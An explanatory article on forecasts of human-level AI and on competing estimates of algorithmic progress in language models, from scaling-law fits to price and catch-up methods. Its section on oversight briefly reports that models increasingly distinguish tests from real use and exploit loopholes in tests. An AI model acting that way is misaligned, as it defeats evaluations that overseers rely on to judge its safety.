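# Algorithmic progress, the pace of AI capabilities and forecasts of human-level AI

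## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power. Developers have also been using far more computing power for each new generation of models, and AI systems now do part of the research. Forecasters combine these trends with expert judgement to estimate when AI will match people across the range of cognitive work, a point usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). These estimates are called timelines. People who have to act on them want to know whether the forecast dates have moved closer, and whether AI is improving faster than people can check it.

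Forecasts have moved closer in recent years, but in December 2026 they still lie more than twenty years apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that AI able to take over AI research from people will arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that nearly all forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

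### The milestones

These dates differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording of both. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its own definition of AGI for its panel. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, finds "AGI" too loose for most purposes and uses narrower terms, which it sets out in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

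| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | A system on the market beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
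| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

The two survey milestones concern feasibility, so a machine that could do a job counts even if nobody buys it. Respondents are told to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The panel's AGI, however, must be on sale, and the panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

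The AI Futures Project wrote operational tests for its own milestones. An AC, if placed in a leading company today and given 5% of the company's computing power, would get the coding done as fast as the human coders could without AI. A SAR must pass that test and also match the "research taste" of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher. Research taste means skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

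One person can give quite different years for two of these milestones without contradiction. An AI that writes all of a company's code may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, and neither skill makes it a top lawyer or structural engineer. At the end of December 2025, Eli Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032. His median for TED-AI, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), was January 2035. The gap widens when the easier milestone is narrower still. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2030 as their median for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, twenty years before their median for AGI.

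The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to defend. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers in aggregate gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. They note that the HLMI question included the assumption of no major disruption to science, while the full automation question followed a series about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about specific jobs may have led respondents to give later dates. Some may also have had adoption in mind despite the instructions. Whatever the reason, a date from this survey is hard to interpret without knowing which question respondents answered.

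Differences in definition explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century, although the panel's AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals and TED-AI has to beat top experts. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, because it limits cost and covers every occupation, but these requirements seem unlikely to account for a gap of a decade or more. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before some of the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. Beyond definitions and timing, the gap seems to reflect real disagreement about how AI will develop.

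Forecasters also use other definitions. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, requires an AI to have general robotic abilities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the question does not require the ability to handle long projects or produce new scientific insights, so an AI could meet its criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

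### Forecasts as probabilities

A timeline is a set of probabilities spread over years, and a single date only summarizes it. Analysts usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how to build such a curve from a survey. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points, then combines the curves. Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging them.

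The median is the date at which the cumulative curve reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical. A milestone that has not yet been reached cannot arrive in the past, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive, so the distribution usually has a long tail towards late dates, which statisticians call skew.

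An invented example shows how far apart the two summaries can be. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds these views about some milestone:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 13% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 5% | 51% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 71% |
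| 2041–2060 | 15% | 86% |
| After 2060, or never | 14% | 100% |

The same forecast has 2028 as its most likely year and 2032 as its median. Even the most likely year has only a 13% chance, and the forecaster gave a 78% chance that 2028 would pass without the milestone, so that outcome would not prove her wrong. It would, however, move her median. Once 2027 and 2028 are gone, half of the remaining 78 points of probability is 39, and the original table reaches 22 + 39 = 61% around the end of 2036 (if the 20% for 2033–2040 is spread evenly across those years). Her median is now four years later, although she has learned only that the milestone did not come early. Some of the lengthening in real timelines happens this way. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster's median stays at the same year as time passes only if she also sees some evidence that the milestone will come sooner.

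Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this one. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for AC put 10% before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032 and 90% before 2085. The first two points are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the wide spread over later years to the shape of the distribution and to the expectation that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly further into the future. If AC does not arrive during the current burst of investment, it could take much longer.

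Confusing the mode with the median has led to misreported forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then AI research in 2027. According to a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, each of the scenario's forecasters thought roughly 2027 was the most likely year for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding forerunner of AC, but their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the central output of a newer model and reported a long delay. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had in fact moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030.

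Forecasts also depend on conditions that people often omit when quoting them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government slowdown would therefore not prove these forecasts wrong. The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and the median moves to somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate questions, but the difference is too large to ignore.

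### What drives progress, and how to read its speed

Forecasts that extrapolate trends start from the inputs to a model, mainly computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. Algorithms here include the model's design and the way developers train it, including the "post-training" that refines a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, though larger initial training runs still help.

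Experts disagree about how much each input matters. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how AI progress would have changed if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. On average, respondents thought progress would have slowed the most if the price of computing had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. The differences were modest, and individual answers varied widely. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

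The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 17 days to train it. Research trials also use compute, and this experimental compute is separate from the compute used in the final training run.

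A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. For a language model, error usually means how badly it predicts the next token. Under the scaling law for compute, each tenfold increase removes about the same fraction of the error that more compute could still remove. If that fraction were 15%, a tenfold increase would leave 85% of the removable error, and a hundredfold increase would leave 72%. Equal reductions in error therefore take more and more compute, but the trend is smooth enough to extrapolate. A better algorithm reaches a given error with less compute, so analysts often express algorithmic gains as a multiplier on training compute and call the product effective compute. Scaling laws don't predict which abilities a model with a given error will have, so forecasters also need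 direct tests of what models can do.

Many of those trends are given as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. A doubling time of 8 months therefore gives yearly growth of about 2.8 times, one of 6 months gives 4 times, and one of 3 months gives 16 times. Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to growth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate. The revision raises its yearly growth from about 4.5 times to 8 times, and its growth over two years from about 21 times to 64 times.

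### What oversight consists of

Oversight is how people find out what AI systems can do and are doing, and how they correct or stop them. Before release, developers and government institutes test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for signs that it will not behave as intended. Once the model is in use, people and automated monitors watch its actions for misuse or misconduct. Outside auditors check the developer's account of its models and safeguards, so that the developer is not the only judge of its own work. Laws can make any of this compulsory and give a public authority the power to intervene. All four take time, and faster development leaves less time between models. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit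 loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities rise quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

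## How algorithmic progress is measured

New models usually combine better methods with more computing power, so a rise in test scores does not show how much each contributed. Analysts separate the two by holding performance fixed and measuring how much less compute or money later models need to reach it. The cleanest approach is to train old and new designs and compare them directly. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had. Few researchers can afford to retrain large language models this way, so most estimates for them rely on records of existing models.

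### Fitting a scaling law to a decade of models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assembled the records that most later work starts from. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected test results for over 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by each model's prediction error on standard test texts from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank collection. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and training data size.

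Their formula builds on a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could remove. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data.

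Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then assumed that better methods make the same parameters and the same data go further each year. If *t* is the number of years since some reference year, then

effective *N* = *N* × e^(*pt*)

effective *D* = *D* × e^(*qt*)

where *p* and *q* are yearly growth rates. These effective quantities replace *N* and *D* in the scaling law. Two models of the same size from different years now have different predicted errors, and the researchers look for the values of *p* and *q* that best match the errors on record.

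Putting the effective quantities into the rule of thumb for training compute, *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, gives effective compute:

effective *C* = 6 × effective *N* × effective *D* = *C* × e^((*p* + *q*)*t*)

The multiplier on physical compute therefore grows at the rate *p* + *q*. It doubles every ln 2/(*p* + *q*) years, and the compute needed for a fixed performance halves over the same period. For illustration, suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. The rates add (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8), so effective compute doubles every 8 months. A run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the reference year would then match a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with the reference year's methods.

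The regression estimates how fast each error term shrinks per year, and the researchers divide that rate by the exponent α or β to get *p* and *q*. Both exponents are well below one, so the division magnifies small errors in the estimated rate. With β at 0.1, for example, effective data would double every year if the data term shrank at 7% a year, but would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 if it shrank at 3.5%. This is one reason estimates of algorithmic progress have such wide ranges.

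The usually quoted estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The range around this estimate depends on the version of the paper, because the first and final versions headline different kinds of uncertainty. In the first version, from March 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues headlined the uncertainty within their one preferred formula, which had a median of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the final version, for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, they headlined the spread across all the formulas they had compared, with a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract of that version labels the interval 90% and the body labels it 95%, so one label is presumably a mistake. The preferred formula alone now gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

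The final range of 2 to 22 months is the better one to use, because several formulas fit the data about equally well and nobody knows which is right. The range is very wide, equivalent to yearly gains of about 1.5 to 64 times, although Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. The older range is still in use. Epoch AI's plain-language summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives 5 to 14 months, and Tadepalli (2026) used the first version's figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* in October 2026.

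Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also divided the improvement in prediction among its causes using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. The 22,000-fold figure is somewhat doubtful because no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute, and an improvement that helps a large model may do little for a small one.

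More fundamentally, developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, since cleaner text and more efficient learning both reduce the amount of text a model needs. The study covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses any gains from post-training.

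### Using a capability score instead of prediction error

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed part of this problem by replacing prediction error with a capability score that merges results from 38 benchmarks. The score reflects everything that went into a model, including post-training. On their scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They model the score as

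*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* now stands for capability and *F* for training compute in FLOP. The slope *k* is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The term *b* is the quality of the methods and data, and it rises from year to year.

Now compare two models with the same capability, an old one with compute *F*₁ and quality *b*₁ and a new one with *F*₂ and *b*₂. Setting the two scores equal gives

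*k* × ln *F*₁ + *b*₁ = *k* × ln *F*₂ + *b*₂

and therefore *F*₁/*F*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*k*). If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

To find *k*, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. They had enough information on three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Within a family, the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute gives *k*. They then used *k* to calculate *b* for other models and measured how fast *b* had risen among those at the frontier of capability. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because the compute of the final training run understates the total compute needed to produce them.

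For the first LLaMA family, *k* is 0.18 and Δ*b* is 0.30 a year. The gain is exp(0.30/0.18) = exp(1.67), or about 5.3, which Ho, Denain and colleagues round to 5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. Cutting compute by a factor of 5.3 lowers capability by 0.18 × ln 5.3 = 0.30, which is the amount a year of better methods adds. The paper writes the logarithm as "log", but it must be the natural logarithm, because base 10 would give a gain of 46 times.

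The other two families give quite different answers:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Δ*b* per year | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The headline estimate uses the average *k* of 0.168 and a Δ*b* of 0.297, which gives exp(1.77), or a factor of about 6 per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, which is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because it runs from the bottom of the interval for LLaMA 2 to the top of the interval for LLaMA 3.1. A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds little to capability, better methods must explain more of the observed improvement, and each unit of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure and could not explain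 it, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also calculated the rate in other ways. Estimating *k* from every model with known compute gives 2.7 times a year at the capability frontier. This is probably too low, because recent models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gives about 20 times a year. Following the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable ones, gives about 9 times a year. Six times a year is a reasonable central value, but the data don't rule out a rate half or three times as large.

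### Tracking the price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from what customers pay to run models, because prices are public while training compute is often secret. It combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running the benchmark. This avoids the common error of comparing only prices per token, since a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason through a problem.

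They fitted the following equation separately for each benchmark:

ln(price) = *a* + *c* × ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)) + *m* × *t*

*Y* is the share of questions the model answered correctly, and *t* is time in years. The transformation of *Y* stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient *m* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−*m*) each year. The researchers kept a model only if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

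The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year. These declines reflect thinner profit margins and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of margins, because any company can download and host these models and competition keeps their prices close to costs. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for science and 4.7 for mathematics. They then multiplied these factors by 0.7 to remove the effect of hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. This leaves a factor of 3.2 a year for science (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 for mathematics (1.4 to 7.9).

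The hardware step may contain a small mistake. Its cited source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% improvement in performance per dollar reduces costs by only 23%. Correcting this would make the two estimates about 3.5 and 3.6. The difference is small compared with the intervals.

The choice of models matters far more. With all open-weight models in the sample, the science estimate after the hardware adjustment is 0.85, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues think this is because many developers optimise for speed or for other skills, so their models are poor evidence about the cheapest way to get a given score. That is plausible, but a filter that drops later models unless they improve on earlier ones also tends to produce falling prices. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. Across open and closed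 models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

The price method measures the cost of running a model rather than the cost of training it. Tadepalli prefers this measure because the cost of running AI determines how many automated researchers a company can operate on a fixed stock of chips. The price method also counts the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer, which is partly why they reach higher scores. Methods that count only training compute leave this out. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, science scores among the models in the filtered sample rose only about half as fast. The slowdown was much smaller for mathematics.

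### Catching up with an old capability and advancing the frontier

The highest estimates come from tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to match an earlier one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied this approach to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, the analyst found every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall of about 60 times a year, and their median gives 16 times, which means the compute needed for a given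 score halved every two or three months.

This measures how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which can differ greatly from how quickly better methods improve the most capable models. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train the first model with a certain capability. A year later, a rival matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by training on the first model's answers. The same capability now takes 20 times less compute. Meanwhile, the first company uses another 10^26 FLOP with its newest methods, and the result is as good as the old methods would have produced with 3 × 10^26. At the frontier, better algorithms have had the same effect as tripling the compute.

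Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can distil the leader's model or use it to generate training data, and they already know that the goal is achievable. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. But algorithmic progress can also be faster at the frontier. If extra compute adds very little there, even a modest improvement in methods is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a very large model with outdated methods to see how much compute the new ones had saved, and companies have little reason to do so. Analysts therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the LLaMA families.

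Catch-up progress matters for predicting how soon many other developers can build what only the leaders can build today, and therefore for any law that uses training compute as a threshold. Forecasts of when AI will reach abilities that no model has yet depend on progress at the frontier, so it would be a mistake to base them on a catch-up rate of 60 times a year.

One critic objected that the catch-up result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models could match them with less compute just by avoiding those inefficiencies, which would be little evidence of progress in the state of the art. The analyst repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16,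 and the critic conceded that the claim about the two models was wrong.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because some efficient models are missing: their developers never disclosed enough to estimate their training compute. OpenAI's o1 may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case including it would have made the later gains look smaller. The weighted average also depends heavily on one score on the index, for which the line covers less than seven months of 2025 and implies a fall of about 30,000 times a year. Without that score, the average drops from about 57 to about 25. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million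 times.

The median of 16 is much more reliable than the average of 60. It is close to the median of about 10 that Ho, Denain and colleagues found by searching their own data for equally capable models that used less compute, though they consider that method unreliable. MIRI's analyst does not rely on the top figure either, and expected a catch-up rate of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's prediction of how much less compute a developer would need a year later to match a particular DeepSeek model implied a factor of about 13. The two disagreed more about how much of the measured change to call algorithmic progress than about what the data would show. The measured rate probably overstates the true one, because developers may tune later models to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

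### How far apart the estimates are

The two central estimates that come closest to measuring frontier progress are about 3 and about 6 times a year. Over three years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by 27 and the higher rate by 216. Part of the difference may be real, since the higher estimate covers more recent models and includes post-training. The uncertainty in either estimate is large enough that the two are consistent with each other.

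Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, put four estimates of efficiency progress on a common scale. Two come from the price method and the first version of the 2024 scaling-law study. The third comes from computer vision, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, and gives a gain of just 1.09 times a year. Pooling the four gives about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted this number to find out whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more chips or people. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer.

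| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Data | Yearly fall in compute or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law: Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | About 2.8× (90% interval about 1.5–64×) | Compute and methods improved together, and post-training is missing |
| Capability score: Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Frontier models with known training compute; *k* from 12 LLaMA models | About 6× (range 1–50×) | Very sensitive to *k*, which rests on three families |
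| Price: Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Open-weight models, April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3× (90% intervals 1.5–6.8× and 1.4–7.9×) | Measures the cost of use, and depends on which models the sample includes |
| Catch-up: MIRI | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Models from 2023–2025 with estimated training compute | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | Short periods, missing models and possibly wasteful starting points |

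## Where the efficiency gains come from and how far they depend on computing power

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known inventions from 2012–2023 to find out which ones saved compute, since overall rates of progress do not show this. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated from historical records. Most of the inventions saved little. The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which saves far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

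### Rebuilding the gain one invention at a time

The researchers, most of them at MIT, first ran ablation experiments, changing one component of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed prediction error. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training), the method of representing word order, and the normalization steps that keep the numbers inside the model within a workable range. Each of these changes cut the compute by less than half. Together with the switch from an older design to the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

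The researchers did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, which pass each token through only part of the network. Published estimates for these three raise the total to about 76, but 22,000 is still 290 times as large.

A second set of experiments looked for gains that grow with scale. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, a standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. A Transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results for each level of compute:

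LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)

*L* is the prediction error, *C* is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. An LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or *C*^1.33, to match the error of a Transformer trained with *C*. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with later refinements had almost the same exponent as the 2017 version (0.093), so the value of those refinements hardly changes with scale.

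Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Under their rule, ten times as much compute meant 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The earlier rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger, so the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, saves more.

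Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the efficiency gains are 352 times from switching from LSTM to Transformer, 3.7 times from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 times from everything else, or about 3,360 times in total. Because the gains multiply, the Transformer's share of the total is a ratio of logarithms, ln 352/ln 3,360, or 72%.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest test runs, which used very roughly 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises this extrapolation as heroic. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, the total of 3,360 could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very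 little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for the size of that advantage, because a 2021 study of speech models found the same pattern.

The reconstruction also leaves more unexplained than the paper reports. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compare 3,360 with 22,000 and find a gap of 6.5 times. But the 22,000 covers only 2014–2023. The same yearly rate over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 gives about 90,000, which widens the gap to nearly 30 times.

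### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues describe measures of algorithmic progress as reference-dependent, meaning that the measured rate depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. An invented case shows why. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, supposes that mixture of experts improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4 times in a run of 10^25. Imagine that a developer adopts it at 10^20 FLOP, never changes its methods again, and makes its runs ten times larger every year:

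| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1× | None |
| 2 | 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.8× | None |
| 5 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4× | None |

Nobody has invented anything since year 0, but an analyst will find that efficiency improves by 29% a year if the reference is the old method, and not at all if it is mixture of experts. A rival that stays at 10^20 FLOP gets a single gain of 10%.

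Using their own fitted curves, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. The 0% follows from their assumption that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Even without that assumption, a high rate of improvement over a 2012 design is not evidence that this year's methods are better than last year's.

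Developers with small budgets have also seen much less progress than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain over a decade could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that would come from better chips under Moore's law.

### Advances that need scale and advances that do not

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts algorithmic advances by how their value changes with scale. Compute-independent advances give similar gains in small and large training runs, while compute-dependent ones help a lot in large runs but help little, or even hurt, in small ones. The paper classes the Transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and layer normalization and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order) as compute-independent.

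The estimates of the large-scale gains come from published training costs. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, about 23 times as much as the smaller of the first two Transformers, which took 3.3 × 10^18. Another older system took about 50 times as much as the larger Transformer.

To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-style models at two sizes, with and without several of the inventions. The compute-independent advances together improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. The better result at the larger size fits the classification, but neither model was large enough to benefit, so the experiment cannot establish how much these advances are worth at scale. It also remains unsettled whether mixture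 of experts is compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues credit it with a gain of about 7 times, mainly in very large models, while the MIT researchers credit it with a gain of 2 times at any scale.

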